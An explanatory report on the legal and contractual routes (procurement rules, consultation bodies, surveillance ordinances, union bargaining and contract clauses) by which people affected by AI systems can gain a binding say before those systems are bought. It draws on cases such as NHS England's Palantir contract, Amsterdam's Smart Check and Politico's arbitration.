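# Giving affected groups a binding say before an AI system is bought or deployed

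## What does it mean to have a binding say before an AI system is bought?

Public bodies and employers buy many of their AI and data systems from outside suppliers. The patients, welfare claimants, tenants or workers affected by these systems usually have no part in the contract. Several legal routes can give these people leverage before the purchase, including collective bargaining, laws that require the consent of employee representatives, impact assessments, procurement rules, votes by elected councils and contracts with community groups. The most important difference between these routes is whether the buyer may lawfully go ahead after the people affected have said no.

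In most purchases, the buyer can go ahead without the agreement of the people affected. In November 2023 NHS England, which runs the National Health Service in England, chose a consortium led by the US data company Palantir to supply its Federated Data Platform, software that links hospital information such as waiting lists, operating theatre schedules and discharge plans. It is more a data platform than an AI system, but public bodies buy AI in much the same way. NHS England's *Contract explainer* describes an open tender in which assessors judged suppliers on financial stability, commercial compliance, technical capability, information governance, data security and social value. These criteria did not include the agreement of patients or hospital staff.

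Opposition to the contract grew after it was signed. According to *Public and politicians urged to back NHS Palantir campaign* (2026) by DAUK, a campaigning organisation of frontline doctors, 112 MPs and six councils had by October 2026 backed a call for ministers to use a break clause to leave the contract in February 2027. Instead, the health minister, James Frith, announced a two-year extension to 2029 and a new tender starting in late 2027, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*. The objectors may have helped to bring about that tender, which will favour open standards, but none of them had the power to make ministers end the contract.

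An affected group consists of the people whose work, rights, services or surroundings an AI system changes, whether or not they use it. It can include a patient who never sees the hospital's software. The boundary of such a group is hard to draw. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2025) compares American and European laws on privacy and AI and finds that some refer to civil society organisations, others to "impacted groups" and others to marginalised communities. Colorado's law on facial recognition is one of the few that try to define the group, and its definition covers, for example, census areas where more than 40 percent of households have low incomes. Almost none of the laws explain what it means to represent such a group.

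A binding say is a legal or contractual power that the decision-maker cannot lawfully ignore, such as a veto, a duty to reach agreement or a required vote. In a consultation, the decision-maker asks for views but may disregard them. A veto is the power to block a decision by refusing consent, and an override is a rule that allows another body or an emergency clause to set that refusal aside. Kaminski and Malgieri know of no privacy or AI law that requires companies or agencies to adopt affected people's recommendations. They discuss a proposed "hard veto", under which a regulator would make a company heed a refusal. Binding powers therefore have to come mostly from other sources, especially labour law, local ordinances and contracts.

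People without a binding say can sometimes still stop an AI system. In 2019 the landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-stabilised building in Brooklyn, told tenants that facial recognition would replace their keys. The tenants feared that the technology would misidentify women and people of colour, and that the landlord would use the data to evict them. They protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint, and the landlord dropped the plan. Gilman, who recounts the case in *Democratizing AI*, argues that a city rule on public input might have prevented the dispute. Without a binding say, the tenants had to organise to gain influence, and a more stubborn landlord might have kept fighting them.

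### The ladder of citizen participation

The usual scale for degrees of participation comes from city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) looked at US federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, many of them under Model Cities, and sorted what officials called participation into eight levels by how much power citizens had over the result.

On the lowest rung, manipulation, officials use rubber-stamp committees to engineer support. On the next, therapy, they treat residents' powerlessness as a condition to cure. Informing is a one-way flow of information from officials to citizens. Consultation adds surveys and hearings, but no assurance that anyone will act on what citizens say. Placation gives citizens an advisory role, perhaps with a few seats on a board, while officials keep the right to decide. In partnership, citizens and officials share decisions through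 negotiation, and neither side can change the ground rules alone. Delegated power gives citizens a majority of the seats or a veto if negotiation fails. On the top rung, citizen control, residents run the programme themselves.

A binding say begins at partnership, the sixth rung. Most AI practice sits well below that. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, who adapt the ladder to AI, place users at informing or consultation at best. The mechanisms available to affected groups are spread across the ladder, and their places on paper are roughly these:

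| Mechanism | Rung | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic impact assessment: a structured review of the harms an automated system may cause | Consultation, often lower | The organisation may ask affected people, then decides for itself |
| Procurement rules | Informing to placation | Residents may see the documents or advise, but the buyer picks the supplier |
| Surveillance ordinance: a local law requiring public review and a council vote before a city acquires surveillance technology | Consultation for residents | The binding vote belongs to the council |
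| Effects bargaining: negotiation only over the consequences of an adoption the employer has already decided on | Partnership on the consequences | The union has no say on adoption itself |
| Decision bargaining: negotiation over whether to adopt a system | Partnership | Adoption itself is on the table |
| Co-determination: a rule that the employer needs the agreement of elected employee representatives, or a ruling in its place | Partnership, close to delegated power | The employer cannot act alone |
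| Community benefits agreement: a contract in which a developer promises local groups benefits or limits, usually for their support | Partnership | Once signed, neither side can rewrite it alone |

A city council's vote is hard to classify. If the council represents its residents, its vote is their binding say. Arnstein gives both sides of the argument over whether councils do. Daniel Moynihan held that they represent the community. Adam Walinsky replied that Bedford-Stuyvesant, a New York district of 450,000 people, had received no urban renewal money in the programme's first 15 years. A council answers to the whole city, and the people watched by a new camera network may be a small part of it.

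Arnstein acknowledges that the ladder is a simplification, since in practice there might be 150 rungs, and neither officials nor citizens form a single bloc. Nurses and patients, for example, can want different things from the same software. The rungs measure how much power people hold but not when they hold it, although Arnstein notes in passing that people who learn of a plan late have little chance to change it. With purchased technology, when people get a say can matter as much as how much power they have.

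### The stages of a purchase

Procurement is the process by which an organisation defines a need, invites offers, chooses a supplier, signs a contract and later renews or ends it. While the buyer is defining the need, it has spent almost nothing, and an objector can still argue for a different system or for none. When the buyer publishes its requirements and suppliers bid, it is still easy to add conditions, such as a limit on what the supplier may do with the data, within legal limits that vary by jurisdiction. By the time the buyer awards the contract, usually the only question left is which bidder should win. The contract then fixes the price, the length of the term and the terms of exit. Once the system is in use, staff retrain, records move and other services start to depend on it. Renewal reopens the decision, but by then the organisation already relies on the system.

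Affected groups lose influence partly because decision-makers become committed to a plan. Gilman advises involving the public before that happens, because later input tends to be token. The technology can also reduce their influence. Davies, in *Making the case for public participation in AI procurement*, gives the example of AI-based case notes in social work. Before such a system arrives, clients, frontline staff and managers can change a practice by talking it over. Once the workflow is built into the software, changes may have to go through whoever manages the technology contract. This affects social workers daily, as well as the children and families whose histories the system records.

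Even an open-minded buyer has reason to require a weightier objection after the purchase than before it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system will bring benefits of 1.5 million and cost 1 million up front. An objection's weight is the harm the buyer accepts the system would do, measured in the same units. Before the purchase, the system is worth 0.5 million to the buyer, so an objection that weighs more than that should stop it. Once the buyer has paid, the 1 million is gone either way, and removing the system would cost another 0.3 million. Keeping it brings 1.5 million less the harm, while removing it loses 0.3 million, so removal makes sense only if the harm exceeds 1.8 million.

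In general the objection must outweigh the benefits, less the money still to spend, plus the cost of leaving. The same rule gives the threshold at other moments:

| Moment | Still to spend | Cost of leaving | Objection must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before purchase | 1.0 million | 0 | 0.5 million |
| Half paid, nothing installed | 0.5 million | 0 | 1.0 million |
| Paid and switched on | 0 | 0.3 million | 1.8 million |
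| Renewal, at the same price for the same benefits again | 1.0 million | 0.3 million | 0.8 million |

Even if everyone acts in good faith, the harm must be more than three times as large for a complaint to succeed in the third row as in the first. Renewal lowers that threshold much of the way, but not back to its original level. These figures also assume that the buyer counts the harm in full. If the buyer gives harm to outsiders half weight, the harm would have to reach 1 million before the purchase, or 3.6 million after it, for a complaint to succeed. A veto deals with that problem by letting the people who bear the harm decide how much it counts.

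The NHS contract with Palantir was easier to leave than most. NHS England committed to only three years, to March 2027, with optional extensions to 2031, and says that it can export its data at any time and that patient records stay in other systems. Even so, a government review found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months, according to a Financial Times report quoted in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract* (Hegarty, 2026). Hegarty, writing for the campaign group Foxglove, objects that the contract already obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after a termination. That is a good answer to the four-month problem, but it would have kept Palantir involved until about the same date as the extension. The new tender should take 18 months, so it would have had to start in about September 2025 for a successor to be ready by March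 2027. To be useful, objections had to come by then, more than a year before ministers announced their decision.

Lock-in may not be the only reason ministers kept the platform. In an answer on Parallel Parliament's *NHS* page, a minister said that 168 NHS trusts had signed up to it and credited it with better use of operating theatres and shorter waits for diagnosis. Ministers who believed this would have had reason to keep the platform even if leaving had been easy, and the public record does not show how much each reason mattered.

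An argument against deciding early is that people know least about a system before anyone has used it. Amsterdam developed an algorithm called Smart Check to flag welfare applications for further investigation. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city planned a pilot from April to July 2023, with an employee checking each label. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city had followed emerging best practice and found only in the pilot, with live applicants, that the system was still not fair and effective. A group that vetoed Smart Check before the pilot would have had to act on suspicion. A small pilot followed by a fresh decision is a reasonable compromise, provided that the buyer has not yet committed to paying the full price and the affected group still has a binding say when the results come in.

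### Six questions to ask of any mechanism

A right to a binding say can have strong written terms and still fail in several ways, and asking six questions will reveal most of them. Philadelphia's Model Cities programme, one of Arnstein's cases, shows how the questions can be answered. The city wrote an application of more than 400 pages for federal money and asked community leaders to endorse it at a hastily called meeting. The leaders threatened a protest, won time to review the application, and replaced its section on participation with their own, which the city adopted word for word. They had this leverage because the city wanted their support before the money arrived.

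1. Who holds the power? In Philadelphia it was the Area Wide Council, a federation of neighbourhood organisations with five of the eleven seats on the policy committee. The holder might equally be a union, an elected works council or a city council, and each answers to different people.
2. What triggers it? The Philadelphia power applied whenever the city's planning agency wanted to send a plan to the city council. For AI a great deal turns on whether a software update or a new use of an old system counts as a fresh decision.
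3. What happens after a no? The plan could not go forward until the two sides had negotiated their differences. Elsewhere a refusal may send the matter to an arbitrator, or merely delay it.
4. Who can override the refusal? Federal law gave Philadelphia's city council the final veto over the plan. In Richmond, California, the council agreed to a citizens' counter-veto, but its terms were ambiguous and nobody had tested them when Arnstein wrote.
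5. Who pays for expert help? The Area Wide Council had a subcontract worth more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own organisers, planners and technicians. Kaminski and Malgieri know of no privacy or AI law that funds anything similar for affected groups, and without it people may have to judge a system on the word of the buyer or the seller.
6. What remedy follows a breach? Arnstein mentions none for Philadelphia. Had the agency sent up a plan without the residents' agreement, their recourse would probably have been the one they started with, which was to protest.

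## Why does consultation so often leave a system unchanged?

By the time an organisation consults people about an AI system, it has usually decided that it wants one. It asks them how the system should work, and their answers can improve it. But if they object to having the system at all, the organisation can lawfully go ahead anyway.

The most detailed evidence on how common this is comes from Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*. They selected 80 papers on projects that used participatory methods to design an AI system, drawn from the ACM Digital Library, a large collection of computing research, and the proceedings of leading AI conferences. Two of the researchers coded each paper for why the project involved people, what was open to change, who took part and how.

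| What the project did | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Let people influence the user interface | 80 |
| Went back to the same people more than once | 18 |
| Let people help to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Let people comment on the model, its inputs, its objective or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Involved community members from beginning to end | 3 |
| Let people rule out AI as the solution | 0 |

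In 74 projects the leaders picked the participants themselves. Of the 68 that asked people for their preferences or values, for instance through surveys, interviews or role-play, 57 asked only once.

The zero in the last row is partly due to the search, because a project whose participants talked the researchers out of using AI would probably never have become a paper about designing an AI system. The search is a less likely explanation for the other rows, since researchers who choose and publish on participatory methods probably take participation more seriously than an ordinary public buyer does. Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors, who blamed short timetables, small budgets and priorities set higher up. These researchers could often discuss with participants how an organisation would deploy AI, but not whether it would. One said that "participatory" frequently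 meant two hours of someone's time, but thought this was still better than nothing.

*To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, cites a recent review of 80 participatory AI initiatives, the vast majority of which consulted people only on narrow details. The essay does not name the review, but it is almost certainly the one by Delgado and colleagues, since the number and the result match, so the finding should count once. The essay also reports from fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines that even where people had real influence over a system's design, control often went back to whoever had built or commissioned it after launch.

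Corbett and colleagues (2023) applied Arnstein's ladder to research on participatory AI. They too found that most of this work informs or consults people, according to *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025). The two reviews cover the same field and probably share many papers, so their agreement is reassuring but not surprising.

### The argument about records

The pattern in these counts has survived years of criticism. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, attribute this to what they call the legibility trap. They take the idea from James Scott, who argued that states simplify the people and places they govern to administer them.

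They argue that a public agency has to account for what it does and can account only for what it has written down, so it needs a way to record participation, such as attendance figures, coded comments or compliance reports. Officials fix these categories before they meet anyone, in procurement documents, ethical review templates and reporting rules. A request to protect data or change a feature fits the categories. A demand not to deploy the system doesn't, and neither does testimony that the agency has long harmed the speaker's community. Officials leave such statements out, or enter them as one preference to weigh against others. The agency can then truthfully report that it consulted people, although the objection that would have limited it most is missing from the record.

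If this is right, sincere officials and skilled facilitators will not solve the problem, because it can arise without anyone acting in bad faith. A legal duty to consult will not solve it either, because someone has to verify that the agency complied, and verification also favours input that fits on a form. Pandey and Saxena also argue that testifying repeatedly without an answer is itself harmful, because it wears down people's ability to act politically. Their evidence for this is mainly a remark by one Detroit organiser, Tawana Petty, that she was "beyond exhausted".

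They tested the argument on 22 public documents about three American cases: eight on a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seven on police facial recognition in Detroit and seven on Oakland's surveillance ordinance. In each document they looked at whether community members spoke in their own words, how the text described their contribution, how it justified decisions and where it placed their views. They also looked for things people had said elsewhere that the document left out. The first author coded the documents in date order within each case, and the second author coded all 22 independently. They resolved differences by discussion and did not report how often they had disagreed.

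Most of the argument depends on the search for omissions, which also takes the most judgement. To know what a record omits, a coder needs a separate account of what people said. Pandey and Saxena meant to include one community-written document for each case, but the eight documents they list for Allegheny are all official. For Detroit, their source for the crucial council debate is a radio station's report, so an omission there may be the reporter's and not the city's. All three places had organised opposition, and they acknowledge that they have not tested the idea where civil society is weaker.

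### Allegheny County's screening tool

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores families for risk when someone calls the county's hotline to report suspected child maltreatment. The county asked suppliers for "decision support tools" in 2014, so it planned from the outset to use some kind of tool, and it began using this one in August 2016. It also commissioned an ethical review and evaluations, and presented the process as a model of responsible practice.

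In a public FAQ, the county wrote that community engagement had been a priority throughout and counted six project meetings, including three early ones to collect feedback from outside stakeholders. Pandey and Saxena compared this with the county's process evaluation, which lists the stakeholders as caseworkers, supervisors and other staff of the human services department, along with service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents lists families whose data the tool uses as participants. A parent could have attended with an advocacy group without being recorded, but the county could still report six meetings without reporting anything an affected family had said.

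The evaluation describes a discussion about data, in which people asked whether the tool would collect or share anything new about families. The presenters replied that it used only data the county already held. Affected families' more basic objection was that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to a child. That objection does not appear in the official documents. The ethical reviewers found it hard to think of an ethical argument against using the most accurate tool available, but greater accuracy would not satisfy a parent who thinks poverty should not count as evidence.

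The evidence of what families thought comes from a 2019 study by Brown and colleagues, published three years after the tool went live, and it cannot show that anyone raised the objection at the county's meetings. But Vaithianathan, who co-wrote that study, was also the lead author of the county's report on developing the tool. People close to the project had therefore heard the objection by 2019, yet Pandey and Saxena found no sign of it in the county's later documents, including a 2024 evaluation.

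Staff had more influence than families because they could override the tool in individual cases. In a study by Cheng and colleagues that Pandey and Saxena cite, the algorithm alone produced a 20 percent disparity between the rates at which the county took forward reports about Black and white children. The workers' judgement reduced the disparity to 9 percent.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

While Amsterdam was developing Smart Check, its model for flagging welfare applications, it consulted the Participation Council, a formal body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of their organisations. Officials presented the plan in late 2021 and answered questions. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council considered the use of variables such as year of birth discriminatory and objected to the city running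 algorithms on residents' data without democratic control. It also thought the intrusion was disproportionate, since only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

The city dropped age and some other variables, reduced the number of factors in the score, and carried on. This addressed one of the Participation Council's reasons but not its conclusion, and the law allowed the city to do this. Under the Council's governing ordinance, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), the Council could advise the city's executive on welfare policy with or without a request, and the executive had to weigh the advice expressly. The Council had four weeks to answer a request and could extend this once by four more. The executive would disregard late advice, and the explanatory notes add that the city's decisions may not wait for it. The ordinance provided no power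 to block or delay a project and no appeal, and it did not require the executive to explain why it had rejected advice.

Amsterdam therefore only partly fits Pandey and Saxena's argument. The city recorded the demand not to deploy as formal advice and later published a fair summary of it. The Algorithm Register, where a resident would be more likely to look, is closer to what they describe. Its entry on Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, has headings for the model's advantages, human checks and risk assessments, but doesn't mention that the benefit recipients' own council had advised against it. Still, better records would not have helped much, because the city was free to disregard the objection.

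The first test of the model, two months after the advice, confirmed part of the Participation Council's fear. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team adjusted the training data until the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants closed, and in 2023 it ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. The results were again biased, this time against women and people with Dutch nationality.

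Accounts of the rest of the pilot contradict each other. According to the city's page, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people. The Pulitzer Center published an investigation by journalists who had obtained several versions of the model and its results through a records request. They reported that the model flagged more applicants than before and was no better than caseworkers at picking out those who needed a second look. The journalists' account is more persuasive because they had the data, while the city's page gives no figures. In both accounts, the deciding factor was that the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate.

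For that reason the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project in November 2023. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city, had recommended this earlier that month. Groot Wassink later told the city council that he would have found a biased pilot very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. He had reason to worry, because the national government had resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which the state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud. Stopping was also cheap because the city had built the model itself and had no supplier's contract to end, although it had already spent about €500,000 on Smart Check and another €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

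The Participation Council thus got the result it wanted 20 months after asking for it, because a politician acted on test results. The elected city council had little more influence over the pilot. Officials told its members about the project only in the month they planned to start testing, and in April 2024 it voted to endorse a decision the alderman had already made.

In January 2024, not long after the project ended, the city abolished the Participation Council by repealing its ordinance. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) explains that an evaluation had found the system was not working properly. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a successor, which can also only advise. It bars former members of the old council, with the stated purpose of giving other people a turn. No document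 links the repeal to Smart Check, but a body that the city can abolish at will is poorly placed to restrain the city.

### Four conditions for real constraint

From their three cases Pandey and Saxena derive four conditions under which participation can constrain an agency:

1. The law contains a power to refuse, written before any particular consultation begins.
2. The body that holds the agency to account is legally independent of it.
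3. The agency has to show that the system is justified, so objectors do not have to prove that it is harmful.
4. The agency has to account for the system every year while it remains in use.

All four conditions come from Oakland. They are sensible, but three cases are too few to establish them. Because the conditions appear together in the only place with a partial success, the comparison cannot separate their effects, and one of them might account for nearly all of that success. Pandey and Saxena trace the conditions to the strong local campaign that won the ordinance, so all four might also be by-products of that campaign. They write that other places could reproduce each condition without Oakland's history, but none of their cases shows a place doing so. They also accept that the conditions are not enough on their own, since Oakland's volunteer commissioners had no full-time staff and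 could not get the documents they requested from the police.

Pandey and Saxena say a single well-designed process would prove them wrong if it gave a community real accountability over a deployed public AI system without any outside legal authority. They found no such process in the literature they reviewed. But that literature includes the 80 projects in Delgado and colleagues' review, and hardly any of those offered people that kind of control to begin with.

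Amsterdam, which they did not study, can serve as a further test.

| Condition | Smart Check |
|---|---|
| Power to refuse | None. The Participation Council could only advise |
| Independent body | In part. The ordinance's notes call it independent, but the executive appointed its members and funded it |
| Burden of proof on the agency | In practice, yes. The project had to prevent unintended discrimination with certainty |
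| Yearly review | No, but the pilot had an end date and an evaluation |

Smart Check ended although nobody outside the city government could refuse it. The burden of proof and a set date for the city to review the results seem to have mattered most. The case does not meet Pandey and Saxena's test for a counter-example, because the system never got past a pilot and the Participation Council could not enforce the burden. The project's manager wanted perhaps another 12 months to refine the model, and a different alderman might have agreed. A burden of proof that officials apply to themselves can work, but the people affected depend on officials continuing to apply it.

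### What consultation can improve

Consultation can change a system considerably when people accept that it should exist but disagree with parts of it. On the Participation Council's advice, Amsterdam removed age from Smart Check before using the model on live applicants. ECNL's *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development* describes another AI project, for which the city set aside €30,000 for participation. It surveyed 862 residents, held a focus group of about 40, and then worked on the design with a panel of 15 that deliberately included critics of AI. The survey was meant to keep the panel aware of what most people cared about. Participants can also contribute skills that designers lack. Elmqvist and colleagues cite a project in which people without formal training helped build machine translation for more than 30 African languages.

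The interviewee who thought two hours of consultation were better than nothing had a point, provided that those hours can still change something and nobody later presents them as consent. The second condition is harder to guarantee, because an agency that has held a consultation has a strong incentive to cite it when defending the system.

Participatory design, the tradition behind these methods, originally relied on trade unions rather than the organiser's goodwill. It grew out of projects that Scandinavian researchers and unions ran together in the 1970s, when workers feared that computers would replace or deskill them. Elmqvist and colleagues write that there was less resistance to new technology because workers had influence over how employers introduced it. According to Pandey and Saxena, UTOPIA, a project in this tradition, produced a legal agreement backed by union authority. Workers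 there advised on the technology through an organisation that was independent of the employer and could hold the employer to the result.

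## What can unions win by bargaining over AI?

Unlike consultation, a union contract binds the employer, because the union can take a breach to an outside arbitrator. American and Canadian unions have used contracts to limit how employers use AI, and one American publisher agreed to shut down an AI product after breaking such a contract. But very few unions have won a say over whether the employer buys a system, in large part because of how American law classifies the subjects of bargaining.

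### Decisions and effects

The National Labor Relations Act governs bargaining in most private companies in the United States. It requires an employer to bargain in good faith over wages, hours and working conditions, which lawyers call mandatory subjects. The employer may not change these on its own until the two sides agree or reach a genuine deadlock, known as an impasse. Most other lawful topics are permissive subjects, which the two sides can negotiate if both want to. The employer may act on these without bargaining, and the union may not strike over them.

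The line between the two comes mostly from two Supreme Court judgments. In *Fibreboard* (1964), a manufacturer had replaced its own maintenance staff with a contractor's workers, who did the same jobs in the same plant. The Court held that the company should have bargained over that decision first, partly because it had put no new capital into the business. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wanted to keep the ruling narrow. He wrote that a company investing in labour-saving machinery makes a decision at "the core of entrepreneurial control" and has no duty to bargain over it.

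In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home in a dispute over its fee and dismissed the cleaners who worked there. The Court drew on Stewart's reasoning and held that the company could end the contract without bargaining, but still had to bargain over the effects on the cleaners, such as severance pay, early enough for the talks to matter. For decisions that eliminate jobs but depend on the economics of the business, the Court required bargaining only if its benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. It declined to decide how this test would apply to automation.

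An employer shopping for AI therefore has a different legal position for each kind of system:

| System | Employer's probable duty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that tracks or scores employees | To bargain over the decision | It changes working conditions directly. In *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997) the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, held that an employer had to bargain over installing hidden cameras |
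| An AI service that takes over work staff now do | Uncertain | As in *Fibreboard*, the employer gets the same work done by other means. But the service is also labour-saving machinery, which Stewart would have exempted |
| An AI feature in the product the employer sells | To bargain over the effects only | The Court counted product design among the choices that belong to management |

The middle row covers much of what worries workers about AI. An employer who is unsure whether it must bargain has an incentive to treat the purchase as exempt, because a union that disagrees has to persuade the Board afterwards.

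If the employer owes only effects bargaining, it can choose a supplier, sign the contract and then tell the union, as long as talks on the system's effects begin before it goes live. By then the employer has spent money, so the union needs a stronger objection to succeed.

Decision bargaining gives a union more power, but not a veto. The Act doesn't require either side to concede anything, and after an impasse the employer may carry out its last offer. The union gains time, a right to relevant information, and the chance to strike before the employer has acted. It can mostly use that chance only when a contract is up for renewal, because American unions usually promise not to strike while a contract is running. For a union too weak to strike, decision bargaining can be close to consultation.

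State laws govern most public employers, and some allow bargaining over fewer subjects. The Washington House of Representatives' *House Bill Report HB 1622* (2025) explains that the state's labour commission asks whether a subject mainly affects working conditions or mainly lies at what Stewart called the "core of entrepreneurial control". For civil servants in state agencies, Washington law goes further and forbids bargaining over management's use of technology, so a state agency there couldn't lawfully negotiate over whether to use an AI system even if it wanted to.

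Canadian law bans strikes while a contract is in force, so a union that objects to a new system during that time must rely on the rules for technological change in its contract or in statute. The federal labour code, which covers industries such as banking and telecommunications, requires employers to give 120 days' notice of a technological change likely to affect a significant number of employees. The union may then ask the labour board for permission to reopen bargaining.

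### What the contracts contain

Unions can win by contract what the law does not give them, including a role in permissive subjects. The largest collection of such terms is the UC Berkeley Labor Center's *Negotiating Tech* (Kresge 2025), which reviewed over 500 agreements and drew provisions on workplace technology from more than 175. That is about a third, but the agreements are not a random sample, and many of the clauses predate current AI. In a survey of union members reported in Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), about 38 percent said their contract had at least one provision on the narrower topic of automated management or surveillance. Members may not know their contracts well, so the true share could be higher or lower.

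Contract clauses on AI vary a great deal in strength. Most of the examples below come from a toolkit by the teachers' union AFT (2026), which collects recent clauses from education.

| Clause | Example | If the union objects |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Brown University must tell its postdocs' union about AI policies that affect working conditions, and discuss them | The employer can go ahead |
| Joint committee | A faculty committee at Heartland reviews proposed AI tools for teaching and makes "formal recommendations" | The employer can go ahead |
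| No layoffs | Eastern Illinois University may not lay off union-represented staff "as a direct result" of generative AI | The employer can go ahead but must keep the staff |
| Limit on use | Hollywood studios may not require writers to use AI, under the contract that ended the 2023 writers' strike | The employer can use AI only within the limit |
| Consent | The University of Michigan needs written consent to imitate the voice or likeness of its library and museum staff | The employer cannot go ahead with that use |

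Many employers agree to notify the union about AI and negotiate over its effects. ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, accepted such terms in December 2023. It must tell the union when AI may affect members' work and bargain over the impact on request. CJR's *In a volatile landscape for AI and labor rights* reports that ABC News agreed to something similar in early 2025, along with meetings twice a year about its use of the technology. Both clauses make bargaining over effects a contractual right, so the union doesn't have to argue about whether the employer has a legal duty to bargain, but neither gives the union a part in choosing the system.

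Heartland's clause is unusual because it covers the purchase itself. On request, the college must give the committee vendor contracts and details of the system's intended functions and data collection. From these, the committee can find out what the supplier may do with students' data, which is hard to learn from a product demonstration. By contrast, the committee at Oregon State University meets only once a year unless the two sides agree otherwise, and a university can adopt several new tools between meetings.

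A no-layoff clause lets the employer buy whatever AI it likes but makes it bear some of the cost. The clause can be hard to enforce because the union has to show that AI led to the dismissals, and an employer with a shrinking budget can usually offer another explanation. ABC's promise covers only current employees, so the network can still shrink the newsroom by leaving vacancies unfilled. Eastern Illinois also promised not to reduce anyone's appointment level because of AI, which closes one loophole.

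The consent clause at Michigan is the strongest in the table, but the right belongs to each employee and covers only that person's voice or likeness, so the university could still buy voice-cloning software. The actors' 2023 contract with the studios is similar. A studio needs an actor's consent to make a digital replica, but to use a wholly synthetic performer it only has to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

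Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have come closest to collective consent. Their 2018 contract barred fully automated terminals and equipment, and barred semi-automated equipment until the two sides agreed on staffing. In June 2024, the union called off talks on a new contract after learning that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automated gate to process trucks without union members. It struck for three days that October. The new contract, which members ratified in February 2025, kept the ban on full automation and allowed semi-automated equipment with job guarantees. Few other unions can close most of a coast's container ports, so the dockworkers' terms are a poor guide to what an average union could get.

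### Kaiser Permanente's agreement

Kaiser Permanente's 2025 negotiations over AI are a more typical test of what cooperation can achieve. Kaiser, a non-profit American health insurer and hospital operator with more than 240,000 employees, bargained with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of them. The conditions were about as favourable as American labour relations offer, because Kaiser has had a formal partnership with its unions since 1997. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) observed the talks and, in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, call the result the first comprehensive effort by a major healthcare employer and its unions to bring workers' views into every phase of AI decisions.

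A joint group spent more than 150 hours on the subject and disagreed mainly about what "early involvement" meant. The unions wanted to take part from the moment someone defined a problem that AI might solve. Managers doubted this was feasible because some plans were confidential and many parts of the organisation made their own technology decisions.

*AI and Technology* (2025), which Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions agreed in August 2025, tends to favour management. Employees' input "will be incorporated" into the life of AI systems, which "may include" identifying problems and designing solutions. A task force of five union and five management members discusses projects that affect at least two of Kaiser's regional markets. It receives information about planned rollouts and makes recommendations, but cannot vote on purchases or delay them. One of its expected outcomes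 is the "successful, accelerated, and sustainable implementation" of AI. Kaiser's firmest duty is to tell the union about any new AI that will monitor productivity or performance. If it doesn't, the union must pursue the matter under its local contract, because the agreement rules out the national dispute procedure.

The task force is placation on Arnstein's ladder of participation, because workers have seats but managers keep the decision. Kochan and colleagues are more enthusiastic, but Kochan had himself presented a framework for involving workers in AI decisions to both sides in 2024, so they are partly assessing his own idea. They acknowledge that much depends on whether Kaiser appoints executives who decide on technology spending. If it does, five union leaders would regularly question the people who control the budget, which could matter more than the text suggests. The task force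 also leaves local bargaining over impacts in place.

Kaiser had its own reasons to sign. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* (2026) reports that frontline workers were more receptive to AI when union representatives they knew reassured them. A union that can make adoption easier therefore has some bargaining power. The Alliance got early information and a forum for discussing it, and its members ratified the last of the contracts in spring 2026 (Kaiser Permanente, 2026).

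### When an employer breaks the contract

Most American union contracts send disputes to an arbitrator, whose ruling binds both sides. The clearest AI case so far concerns the news company Politico. Its journalists' first contract, from 2024, requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. AI used in newsgathering must also meet the company's ethical standards and have human oversight.

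Politico launched two AI products without notice or bargaining. Live Summaries posted unedited AI text on the homepage during the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. Report-Builder wrote 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers, with citations to the journalists' own articles. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), an arbitrator found that the company had broken the contract on notice, bargaining and human oversight, and that Report-Builder's output contained "glaring errors". The NewsGuild is the union that won the case, but its account quotes the decision, and Politico's managers told Press Gazette that they respected the ruling.

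The journalists filed their grievances in August 2024, and the arbitrator ruled in November 2025. The company agreed to close Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries only in May 2026, after months of further negotiation, as NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* reports. A contract clause had stopped an AI system, but it took 21 months, and readers were using the product in the meantime.

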